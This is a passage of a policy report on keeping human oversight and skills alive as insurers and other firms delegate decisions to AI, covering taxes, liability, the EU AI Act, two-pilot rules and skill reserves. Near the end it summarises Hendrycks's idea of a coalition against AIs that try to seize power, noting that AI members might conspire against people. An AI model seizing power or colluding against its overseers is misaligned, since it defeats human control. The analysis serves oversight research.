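An analyst can estimate how reversible delegation is before anyone needs to reverse it. A first measure is the market share of firms that people still run, though a firm whose reviewers approve everything the AI proposes shouldn't count. A better measure is how many people can still do the work unaided, and the only reliable way to find out is to have them do it. An insurer could give its staff a hundred old claims each year with the AI switched off and compare their decisions with the known outcomes. A fuller test could follow the three stages of the Norwegian trial.

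The second is the time needed to retrain people, which depends on how long one person takes to learn and how many teachers are left. Suppose the industry needs 1,000 examiners, and each examiner can train two more in a year, who can then teach others.

| Examiners left | Years until there are 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1 |
| 50 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 0 | Nobody is left to teach |

Losing nine tenths of the remaining teachers adds only about two years to the time needed to restore the skill, but losing the last two teachers could mean rediscovering it from scratch. Retirement alone can cause that loss. If a tenth of the examiners retire each year and nobody replaces them, half are gone in less than seven years.

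The analyst should next check what the surviving files contain. Files that record only what an insurer paid are much less useful for training than files in which an examiner explained why. The analyst should also check whether outside specialists, such as engineers who inspect damaged cars, are still in business, because they may have disappeared along with the examiners if every insurer has stopped hiring them.

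The last thing to measure is the cost of entry. An existing insurer may need only a new department to provide checks, but a newcomer has to set up a whole company. If existing firms refuse to bring checks back, no one will found a firm to provide them unless the extra profit from checks covers the cost of setting it up. How long the new payoffs are expected to last matters here too, as it did for Birch.

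A good result on one of these measurements doesn't make up for a bad result on another. Plentiful records are of little use if nobody can interpret them, and a cheap licence won't help if there is nobody to employ. The analyst should therefore look for whichever shortage would take longest to fix. Changing the payoffs may be enough to bring oversight back in an industry that still has many skilled people, but an equally large change may do nothing for years if nobody has the skill any longer.

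### Could AI teach the lost skills?

AI might be able to teach people the skills that it displaced. It can give each trainee unlimited practice at little cost, and it would remain available after human teachers retire. In Lambiotte's model, faster relearning makes delegation easier to reverse. If people relearned ten times as fast, the ratio of 0.4 would become 4, and they would give up AI once its benefit fell below roughly 0.8, instead of 0.32.

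Some evidence supports this hope. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI did better in their later independent colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors. In the larger Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found more growths while they had AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, however, their later results without it were no better than at the start.

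AI that does the work can also prevent learning. Scientific American describes a trial in which Anthropic's researchers gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The gap was particularly clear on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that human oversight depends on.

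These results may differ because the AI played different roles. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* cites an experiment in which people learned when AI explained the considerations and left the decision to them. When the AI recommended a decision, they made better decisions at the time but learned less. An AI used to train examiners would therefore have to withhold answers that it would give at once if it were used to settle claims. A firm under pressure to work quickly may not want to wait for the trainee.

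Oversight is especially difficult because examiners must be able to notice the AI's mistakes. If Birch's AI undervalues a certain kind of injury and also trains the examiners, they may learn to undervalue it too. An insurer may also want people back because it no longer trusts its AI, in which case that AI would be a poor choice for training them.

A different AI system could help, but two systems that learned from similar data may have the same faults. AI teaching is safest in subjects where something other than an AI can settle who was right. A laboratory can determine whether a growth was an adenoma, so a trainee doctor will find out if the AI was wrong. For a disputed insurance claim, the best available check may be a court judgment or an old file in which an experienced examiner explained the decision.

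## Use taxes, liability and legal duties to make human oversight pay

A government that wants insurers to keep human checks can make those checks more profitable or make unchecked decisions less profitable. A *fitness-altering intervention* is a tax, duty, liability rule or subsidy that changes which practices help an organisation survive and grow. It works whether organisations choose their practices deliberately or market selection determines which practices spread, because both processes depend on payoffs.

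In Alder and Birch's first game, an insurer earned £2 million more by dropping its checks, whatever its rival did. Suppose the government charges every insurer without checks £3 million a year. An insurer that drops its checks alone now earns £9 million instead of £12 million, less than the £10 million it gets by keeping them. If its rival has already dropped its checks, the insurer earns £4 million by dropping its own and £5 million by keeping them. Directors who compare these payoffs will keep their checks. In the replicator equation, u − h changes from 2 to −1, so insurers with checks gain market share even if no director has noticed the charge.

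The charge has to apply regardless of what other insurers do. In the earlier example, the supervisor fined only insurers that checked less than was normal in the industry, so nobody paid the fine once every insurer had dropped its checks.

Persuasion and pledges leave u − h at 2. They may change a director's vote, but an insurer that keeps its checks because its directors believe in them still loses customers to insurers without checks. Information given only to directors has the same weakness. Information given to customers can do more, because customers do the selecting. A label that told motorists which insurers keep these checks would work like a subsidy if enough motorists cared.

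A tax would still work slowly if it acted only through market selection. If it gave insurers with checks a growth advantage of 5 percentage points a year, their market share would take 88 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent.

### Six policies in one model

Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies in their automation model, in which each firm bears only part of the consumer spending that its layoffs destroy. In the earlier example with ten firms, each firm automates 66.5 per cent of its tasks, although 35 per cent would be best for all of them together. Applying their formulas to that example gives these results:

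| Policy | Rate firms choose | Jointly best rate |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 66.5% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% |
| Retraining that halves workers' lost wages | 68.3% | 52.5% |
| Giving workers all the profits | 63.6% | 35% |
| Agreement among nine of the ten firms | 38.5% for members | 35% |
| Tax of 0.315 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A policy changes how much firms automate only if it changes what a firm gains by automating one more task. A basic income adds the same amount to consumer spending however much firms automate, so it doesn't change that gain. It could even make matters worse, because higher profits may attract new firms, and each firm then bears a smaller share of the loss it causes. A tax on profits fails because a firm that keeps 70 per cent of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible.

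Retraining narrows the gap by reducing the harm, but closes it only if laid-off workers recover all their lost income. Profit-sharing returns some money to consumers, but in this example they spend only half of it on the industry's products. Firms wouldn't share profits voluntarily, since each would pay the full cost and receive only a small part of the extra spending.

The agreement among nine firms would not last, although it looks nearly as good as the tax. Each member would earn more by leaving, and the others can't easily observe how much that member automates.

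The tax works because it charges a firm for the damage to its rivals. Each automated task reduces spending by ℓ, and the firm that automates it already bears ℓ/N of that loss, so the right tax is the remainder, ℓ(1 − 1/N). Falk and Tsoukalas accept that automation is hard to measure, but point out that a tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records that a rival could never see. The tax needn't be exact, because the firms' joint loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual tax and the right one. A tax half the right size therefore removes three quarters of the loss.

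The government could spend the revenue on retraining workers, which would reduce the harm and therefore the tax needed later. But this tax is too low if AI also produces more per task than workers do.

### How the mechanism changes the tax

Falk and Tsoukalas calculated their tax for firms that maximise their own profit. The tax for firms selected by relative profit is this report's own calculation.

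Lost spending does not affect relative profit, so with a tax of τ on each automated task, the rate that gives the highest relative profit is (s − τ)/k. The jointly best rate is (s − ℓ)/k, so the tax has to equal the whole of ℓ. With ℓ at 0.35, the two taxes are:

| Number of firms | Tax if firms choose deliberately | Tax if relative profit selects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.233 | 0.35 |
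| 10 | 0.315 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.35 |

With two firms, the right tax depends heavily on whether market selection or deliberate choice is driving automation. If the government sets the tax at 0.175 but firms are being selected on relative profit, they end up automating 52.5 per cent of tasks instead of 35. If it sets the tax at 0.35 but firms are choosing deliberately, they automate only 17.5 per cent. With a hundred firms, the government can set the tax without knowing which cause is at work.

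The right tax on a decision that no human checks often doesn't depend on whether market selection or deliberate choice drives delegation. When policyholders bear all the harm from wrong decisions, the tax should equal the full harm in both cases. It differs between them only when insurers bear part of the harm, as in the earlier example of a scandal.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

An enforced legal duty works like a tax too high for anyone to want to pay. The best-known duty of human oversight is in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* (text as of July 2026) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of *automation bias* (the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends), reverse the system's output and stop it safely.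 When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

None of this applies yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed two deadlines. So there is no evidence yet that Article 14 preserves oversight.

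Its reach will also be limited. Annex III includes AI that prices life and health insurance but does not mention motor claims, so it would probably not help Alder.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and does not deal adequately with other causes of over-reliance, such as the setting people work in. A provider can warn Birch's staff about automation bias, but Birch decides how many claims each of them must review per hour.

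### The second pilot

Aviation has a much older duty of this kind. European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in jets and in aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone with more automation. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, commissioned a study and concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

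*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes what the second pilot contributes. A pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague has become incapacitated, and existing sensors are less reliable than a person. A sleeping pilot can't notice a colleague's incapacitation, and may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. In one simulator exercise, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together.

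Rutten and colleagues expected the change to require expensive equipment and training, and they saw little economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours. Airlines may therefore be under less pressure to drop the second pilot than insurers are to drop their examiners.

Two features of the rule are worth copying. It binds every airline that flies the route, so an airline that puts two pilots in the cockpit can't lose passengers to a cheaper rival that uses one. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a person. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards specific requirements for AI in different parts of aviation.

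US aviation provides some evidence of what happens when regulators grant exceptions. The Federal Aviation Administration had allowed specially trained pilots to fly certain Cessna Citation jets alone, although the jets normally need two pilots. It ended this in September 2026, after its reviewers found improper training and falsified records (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). It denied or rescinded the exemptions of 13 of the 14 training providers. Citations with one pilot had twice the accident rate of those with two. That doesn't prove that a second pilot halves the risk, since bad training may account for part of the difference.

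### Doctors who must sign refusals

American states are imposing similar duties in health care. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). Many states are now regulating how health insurers use AI to decide what they will pay for (PYMNTS, 2026, *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*).

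Since January 2025, California's law has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Illinois went further with therapy in August 2025, barring AI from making therapeutic decisions and setting fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. Horowitz (2026), in *States are writing their own playbook as federal health AI rules remain murky*, finds that states' rules on mental health and other uses differ widely.

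California's rule makes refusals cost more to process than approvals, even if the doctor always agrees with the AI. If a review costs $50, an insurer loses money by contesting a $40 claim. This gives insurers a reason to approve small claims automatically and have people review the expensive ones.

Requiring a person to sign off on a decision does not guarantee that they review it carefully. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system only sped up routine payments. The software was simpler than today's AI, but a law that requires only a doctor's signature would have accepted even these brief reviews as human oversight.

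### Reporting laws for AI developers

California, New York and Illinois also regulate the companies that build the most capable AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

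These laws do little to make human oversight pay. They don't require a person to approve the research that a laboratory delegates to AI. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company the law covers, so it would hardly affect which laboratories grow.

The laws mostly produce information. This can still help if laboratories are choosing deliberately, since a company that would slow down only if its rivals did needs some way to check on them. An audit is a better check than a press release. But if faster laboratories were driving cautious ones out of business, publishing everyone's safety framework would not stop them.

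### Liability and insurance

In the earlier example, directors leave 35 per cent of decisions unchecked if courts make each insurer pay in full for its own mistakes. Selection by relative profit then leads to the same rate, so the government doesn't have to set a tax or know whether the rate results from directors' choices or from selection.

Liability has gaps, though. Policyholders don't sue over errors they never discover. An insurer with £10 million in assets can't pay £50 million in damages, so its owners have reason to ignore most of that risk.

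Rare disasters are a further problem, because a reckless insurer can outgrow careful ones for years before a disaster hits it. Suppose dropping its checks saves Birch £400,000 a year but creates a one in a hundred chance each year of a £50 million judgment. The judgments would cost an average of £500,000 a year, more than the saving, so careful directors would keep the checks. Market selection would still favour dropping them until a judgment came.

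Compulsory liability insurance can fix this by turning the rare loss into a yearly bill. If dropping its checks raises Birch's premium by at least £500,000, Birch is worse off from the first year. This works only if the premium depends on the checks, which an analyst can test by asking for two quotes, one with human reviewers and one without.

Insurance that doesn't take oversight into account may just encourage delegation. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 firms over 300 days, with a language model making each firm's decisions. They ran the simulation three times with insurance against losses from AI failures and three times without it. By the end, 84 per cent of firms used AI when they could buy insurance, compared with 75 per cent when they couldn't. An average of 1.3 firms per run went bankrupt with insurance and 4.3 without it.

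In this simulation, insurance made firms more willing to adopt AI and protected those whose AI failed, which weakens selection against careless firms. The simulation did not measure human oversight. It also held moral hazard constant, meaning that insured firms could not become more careless, so it may miss one way insurance reduces oversight.

### Four ways these rules fail

The cheapest way to obey a duty of oversight is to employ people who approve everything. Suppose a real review of an insurance claim costs £10 and a rubber stamp costs 50p. If the regulator accepts both, an insurer that uses rubber stamps saves £9.50 per claim, and market selection favours it over insurers that pay for real reviews. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that regulators still lack clear standards for when oversight is effective.

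The AI may usually be right, so a low rate of disagreement with it doesn't prove that oversight is nominal. Time per case is better evidence, as the Cigna report suggests, but the best test is to plant errors. A reviewer who catches half of all mistakes would miss ten planted ones in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

Business can also move to places where the rule doesn't apply. If it does, oversight will hold steady among the firms the rule covers while those firms lose market share. A rule is harder to escape if it depends on where the customer lives rather than where the company has its headquarters. An insurer that has to review every claim from a Californian would have to do the same after moving to Texas. There may still be gaps within a state. Under federal law, most state insurance rules don't apply to American employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves,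 so an employer can avoid a state's AI law without moving by paying those bills itself. Plans of this kind cover more than six in ten workers with health cover from an employer.

A rule requiring human oversight may take effect when few people can still do the reviews. The EU postponed its oversight requirement for the uses in Annex III by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. If a tenth of experienced reviewers leave each year and nobody replaces them, 13 per cent will leave in that time. Early signs of a shortage would be vacancies that firms can't fill and requests for more time to comply.

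The firms that gain from delegation may persuade lawmakers to weaken the rule, and they have more money to spend on lobbying as they grow. An analyst can watch for new exemptions, later start dates and smaller enforcement budgets, and check who asked for them. The EU's postponement only partly fits this pattern, because the technical standards were late.

Opponents of delegation lobby too. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* announced on 6 December 2026 that the international transport workers' federation had joined the pilots' campaign against the reduced crews that manufacturers and some airlines support. The federation calls the plans "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". Its members have jobs to protect as well as passengers, but their organised campaigning, which has no counterpart among claims examiners, helps to explain why the two-pilot rule has lasted.

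### The case against such rules

Human oversight can make decisions worse. Suppose an insurer's AI decides 10,000 claims and gets 200 wrong. Reviewers correct half of those errors, but they also wrongly overturn 1 per cent of the 9,800 good decisions. They fix 100 claims and spoil 98, so the insurer has paid for 10,000 reviews to get two more claims right. If a better AI makes only 100 mistakes, the same reviewers fix 50 claims and spoil 99. A legal duty to review claims could therefore make sense when lawmakers pass it but harm the people it is meant to protect once the AI improves.

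A shortage of reviewers can also cause harm. In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing AI that helps to renew prescriptions, which could help patients in areas with too few doctors. Tanner reports that a medical practitioner must authorise every renewal during the first phase, so patients still depend on a practitioner's time. In April, the state's medical licensing board nevertheless recommended suspending the programme because it thought renewals required a fresh clinical assessment.

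Human review doesn't always prevent mistakes either. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, is testing AI to decide in advance whether to pay for certain treatments, and says that a clinician must make any decision to refuse. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients have still complained of errors and long delays.

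The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the EU requires too much of high-risk AI systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the 2026 amendments more cosmetic than real and says they only bought time.

Rules with fixed costs, such as audits, also protect large companies, which was Sacks's objection to Amodei's plan. New York's revenue threshold avoids this problem by exempting small developers, but it exempts reckless ones too. A tax on each unchecked decision is fairer to newcomers, because a firm that makes few decisions pays little.

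Given these objections, a tax or liability is better than a duty where mistakes are common, visible and reversible. An insurer whose AI is better than its examiners can pay the tax and drop the checks, while one with a poor AI would keep them. A duty is safer where a single mistake could kill hundreds of people, because accident figures would come too late to decide whether a second pilot was necessary.

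A duty can also include an exemption. EASA's approach, for example, lets manufacturers try to prove that a cockpit with one pilot awake is equally safe. For AI, lawmakers would have to specify how well a system must perform. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, said at a conference that Tanner covered that nobody knows whether an algorithm for detecting sepsis should be 95 per cent accurate, or whether 80 or 70 per cent would be enough.

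## Keep human-run alternatives in existence and limit who competes with whom

A tax on unchecked decisions helps insurers with examiners grow, but only if some still exist. A government can also keep some human-run insurers in business, which preserves the variety that selection depends on, or change which insurers compete with each other. Neither requires changing the price of delegation.

Markets tend to supply too little variety, a point the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes about ways of life in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). If a million people want a way of life to survive, each sees that their own contribution hardly matters, so they spend their money on other things and that way of life disappears. Similarly, motorists could all want some insurer to keep its examiners but still all buy the cheapest policy.

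Employers face a similar problem in preserving workers' skills. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model firms that can keep workers involved in tasks AI does better. This lowers output now but preserves skill for when the AI fails. Because rivals can hire the workers a firm has trained, firms invest less in skill than they would if workers couldn't leave. The exception is when workers care a lot about what a job teaches them, since firms may then train people to attract them.

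### How large a reserve has to be

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate how much human skill an organisation needs in reserve in case its automated checker fails. Suppose that new training takes four periods to take effect and that a tenth of existing skill is lost each period. The reserve then shrinks three times before the training takes effect, so an organisation that always needs 1 unit of skill must start with 1/0.9³ = 1.372 units. An insurer that would need 100 examiners should therefore keep about 137, or about 209 if training took eight periods.

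Better AI gives firms less reason to hold such a reserve. In Gan and Gan's numerical example, an organisation with the best checker catches 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works. Because the organisation stops routine practice, its staff catch only 21.5 per cent when the checker first fails. A second organisation, with the weakest checker, catches 86.8 per cent while it works and 75 per cent when it first fails. Keeping staff able to catch at least half of all errors at all times would add about 15 per cent to the first organisation's costs and nothing to the second's. As a stopgap, staff could catch 50.6 per cent of errors without any extra skill if they flagged 20 per cent of good work as suspicious instead of 5 per cent.

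Some regulators already require practice. American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, and pass an operating test every year. In a simulation described in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), one day a week without AI preserved 92 per cent more human capability than no required practice. If an insurance claims examiner handles 50 claims a day with AI and 30 without it, one day a week without AI would cut weekly output by 8 per cent, which would put an insurer at a disadvantage if its competitors did not do the same.

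### A reserve that looked better on paper

The United States keeps a fleet of mostly idle cargo ships to carry military equipment overseas in a war. The fleet's history shows how hard it is to know whether a reserve works.

The US Defense Department's Inspector General found that the department had spent $477.8 million maintaining and repairing 35 of these ships from 2016 to 2018, or about $4.6 million per ship per year. Nobody had verified that the ships were ready. The Inspector General also found that the Military Sealift Command, which runs the navy's transport ships, had misreported the readiness of 15 of its own ships.

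In September 2019 the military activated 33 ships without notice. The Maritime Executive's *Activation Exercise Reveals Challenges Facing U.S. Sealift Fleet* (2019) reports that 27 were ready for sea within five days, just above the target of 80 per cent. But according to Inside Defense, only 39 of the fleet's 61 ships were available for missions. Defense News reports that less than half of the fleet would have been fully prepared for a major operation. An insurer could overestimate its readiness in the same way if it tested only the examiners who came to work on the day of the test.

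Qualified crews were also hard to find, officials told Congress, and the ships were 44 years old on average, according to gCaptain. It notes that a later drill did not really test crewing, partly because sister ships left idle could lend crew members. Crews are harder to keep in reserve than ships because sailors need regular work, so the reserve depends on a commercial merchant fleet that employs them in peacetime.

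### Public providers, protected markets and public contracts

American law helps keep that merchant fleet in business by reserving cargo between US ports for American-built ships with mostly American crews. It also gives American ships priority for government cargo. The US Maritime Administration estimated in 2011 that an American-flagged ship cost about 2.7 times as much to run as a foreign one. Despite these protections, the reserve fleet had trouble finding crews, so protecting an industry does not guarantee that it will be large enough when the government needs it.

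Human-run insurers could receive similar support. Suppose motorists spend £10 billion a year on insurance, human checks add 3 per cent to premiums, and an examiner costs £50,000 a year.

| Measure | Yearly cost | How to check that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 137 reserve examiners | £6.9 million | Switch off the AI without notice and count everyone, including absentees |
| Public or non-profit insurer with 5 per cent of the market | £15 million | Have outsiders plant errors among its claims |
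| A tenth of the market reserved for insurers with examiners | £30 million | Plant errors, and see whether firms still train newcomers |
| Public vehicles, 2 per cent of the market, insured only with such firms | £6 million | Make payment depend on surprise tests |

Taxpayers would pay for the public contracts and customers for the protected market. The real costs could be higher, because firms that face little competition may become wasteful. A public insurer would also need a clear instruction to keep its examiners, because an agency without competitors may still cut human checks to save money, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed.

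None of these measures has to give human-run insurers a large market share, since those insurers are most useful as places where others can learn the work. Bostrom similarly distinguishes a group that dies out from one that merely becomes a smaller part of a growing population.

Even one school that keeps teaching a skill can help others recover it. In 2006, the US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, which uses the sun and stars to find a ship's position. The US Navy later reinstated the subject. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, and that one of its instructors shared materials to help the Naval Academy rebuild its course. But Ocean Navigator found that the new teaching was a three-hour segment that left out most of what a celestial navigator does. The shared materials made recovery easier, but the Naval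 Academy still had to decide how much of the skill to restore.

### When groups compete

In Alder and Birch's first game, an insurer gains by dropping its checks, but two insurers with checks earn more than two without them. Competition between groups can favour a practice, such as keeping checks, that is a disadvantage within each group. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) describes a model in which competition between groups favours efficient use of resources, most strongly when groups are small and few members move between them.

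Qiankun Zhong and three colleagues apply this idea to AI in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*. They compare people who use AI as an aid, while doing most of the work themselves, with people who use it as a substitute for their own work. In each generation, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person available. Most learners fall short of that person, but a few do better, and the next generation learns from them.

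Learners have a typical error α, and their results vary by an amount that depends on β. Using AI as an aid reduces both a little, and using it as a substitute reduces both more. In one of the paper's settings, α is 1, β is 0.5 and there are 1,000 people. Using AI as an aid cuts α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent, while using it as a substitute cuts both by half. The paper's formulas then give these results, measured against the person everyone learns from:

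| Use of AI | Average learner | Best of 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.71 | +2.74 |
| As an aid | −0.53 | +2.76 |
| As a substitute | −0.36 | +1.37 |

In a mixed population, those who use AI as a substitute have the highest average skill, so others copy them. But once everyone uses AI this way, results vary less and the best learners improve only half as much in each generation.

A population that uses AI as an aid improves faster in the long run if

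(extra cut in β)/(extra cut in α) > α/[β(0.577 + ln N)]

where N is the number of people and the "extra cuts" are how much further substitute use reduces each quantity. Here the left side is 0.45/0.30 = 1.5 and the right side is 0.27, so the condition easily holds. It is harder to meet for skills such as advanced mathematics, which are difficult to learn and in which beginners tend to make similar mistakes.

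Even when the condition holds, substitute use can still spread before the long-run advantage appears. Zhong and colleagues therefore divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups. At the start, one group did not use AI, one had 10 per cent using it as an aid, and one had 10 per cent using it as a substitute. When people looked for AI habits to copy within their own group 85 per cent of the time, use as an aid spread through all three groups. When they could copy anyone, substitute use took over.

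The 85 per cent result comes from a single run. In a wider test with 100 runs, using AI as an aid won only when people looked within their own group more than about 90 per cent of the time. People must still sometimes look outside their group, though, because otherwise a successful group's habits would never reach the others.

Nobody in this model goes out of business. Practices spread between groups because people copy others who are more skilled, which is imitation rather than selection as defined here. The model also lacks strong empirical support, as its authors acknowledge. Its groups benefit from human work because varied results lead to new discoveries, but claims examiners may not benefit their insurer this way, particularly if policyholders bear the cost of mistakes. Hendrycks raises another doubt about relying on competition between groups, because he expects AI-only groups to beat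 mixed groups unless people contribute something that AIs can't.

### What counts as a strong boundary

Alder and Birch's first game can also show how strong a boundary would have to be. Suppose rules ensure that a share r of each insurer's contests for customers are against insurers with the same practice, while the rest are against random rivals. In the same-practice contests, insurers with checks earn 10 and the others earn 7. In the random contests, insurers with checks earn 2 less than the others. Checks therefore spread if 3r > 2(1 − r), or r > 0.4.

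A rule that only insurers with examiners may cover taxis would create such a boundary. A trade association or a shared pledge would not, because customers could still leave for a cheaper insurer. A boundary around a country would have to stop foreign insurers without examiners from selling to its residents. It would also have to slow the spread of unchecked decisions inside the country, whether through copying or updates from a shared AI supplier.

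Strong boundaries are expensive. On the figures above, requiring examiners across the whole market would cost motorists £300 million a year, ten times as much as protecting a tenth of it. Domestic insurers might also raise their prices once they no longer faced foreign competition. Regulators could be slow to notice that foreign AI had become more accurate than domestic examiners. Publishing error rates from both sides of the border would help them learn which system works better without customers having to switch insurers.

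Preventing examiners from changing jobs would be a poor way to limit competition. It might encourage employers to train them, but Singh and colleagues' model suggests it could also remove a reason to do so, since firms would no longer have to compete for staff. It would also stop trained examiners from helping other insurers restore their checks.

### Ending the competition

A boundary around a country still leaves countries competing with each other. Hendrycks wants companies and states to cooperate closely enough to remove the pressure to compete. He recommends regulating AI like aviation, and points to arms control treaties as evidence that rival states can limit a shared danger.

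He also suggests that AI systems and people form a coalition to restrain any AI that tries to seize power. The idea comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's argument that human groups band together against individuals who try to dominate them. Hendrycks admits that such a coalition would be useless against an AI stronger than all the others combined, and that its AI members might conspire against people. Making them depend on people could help for a while, but he thinks evolution may eventually produce AIs that get around this. Treaties and regulation are more relevant to Alder's examiners, whom the coalition would not help because Birch's AI has not tried to seize power.

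Bostrom argues that partial cooperation can't work in the long run. He imagines a distant future in which people exist as software and buy more and more of their mental abilities from specialised programs. Those who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, so the others outcompete them. Eventually there may be no conscious beings left.

Bostrom thinks we could not prevent more efficient competitors from appearing, because some people alive today would gladly give up the ways of life we value to become more efficient. The alternative is to change the conditions of competition, for instance through taxes and subsidies, so that those ways of life keep a niche. But a country that did this would become less productive than its rivals, and selection would start again among countries. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton* could control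 evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a stable alliance of leading powers. It would have no outside competitors, so being less efficient would not put it at a disadvantage.

Bostrom claims only that a singleton would be necessary if this future were the likely one, not that it is. His argument also depends on how long the "long run" is. Rivals have conquered few states since 1945, so a country could probably protect human-run firms for generations even if its economy grew more slowly. Bostrom has two replies. Software that copies itself could make selection much faster, and governments that expect to fall behind may abandon their policies early. Abandoning them early would be a deliberate choice, which a treaty might prevent without a world government.

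A singleton would bring dangers of its own. Bostrom warns that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent, and adds in *What is a Singleton?* that a small group with a decisive technological advantage might form a singleton. If a world authority had a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming permanently oppressive, the chance of this within a century would be about 63 per cent. Even a well-meaning authority could make a mistake, such as requiring human checks that made medical care worse, and no country would be free to show that another approach worked better.

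A narrower authority is safer and often sufficient, because it only has to cover those who compete over a particular decision. A national regulator can already cover all competing motor insurers if each firm needs its licence to sell policies. Armed forces and AI developers compete across borders, so they would need an international agreement. That agreement could cover a single practice, such as human approval of nuclear launches, and leave everything else to national governments.

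### Choosing a measure

The human-run share in this table should include only organisations whose staff can do the work with the AI switched off. "Large" means these organisations could meet most demand, and "small" means they could do little more than teach others.

| Diagnosed mechanism | Human-run share | Suitable measure | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate choice | Large | Enforceable agreement, tax or liability | Firms find exemptions or delegate in secret |
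| Deliberate choice | Small or none | Training and drills first, then a tax or duty | Vacancies stay open and test scores fall |
| Imitation | Any | Publicise failures and support a successful human-run example | Firms keep copying rivals whose results are poor |
| Selection among firms | Large | Tax, liability or duty that covers every competitor, including newcomers | Human-run firms keep losing customers |
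| Selection among firms | Small | Protected market or public contracts, together with a tax | Protected firms miss planted errors or stop training people |
| Selection among firms | None | Public provider to rebuild the skill, then a tax or duty | The provider can't find teachers or starts relying on AI |
| Selection among states | Any | Agreement among rivals on one practice, with inspections | States outside the agreement gain power or allies because of the practice |
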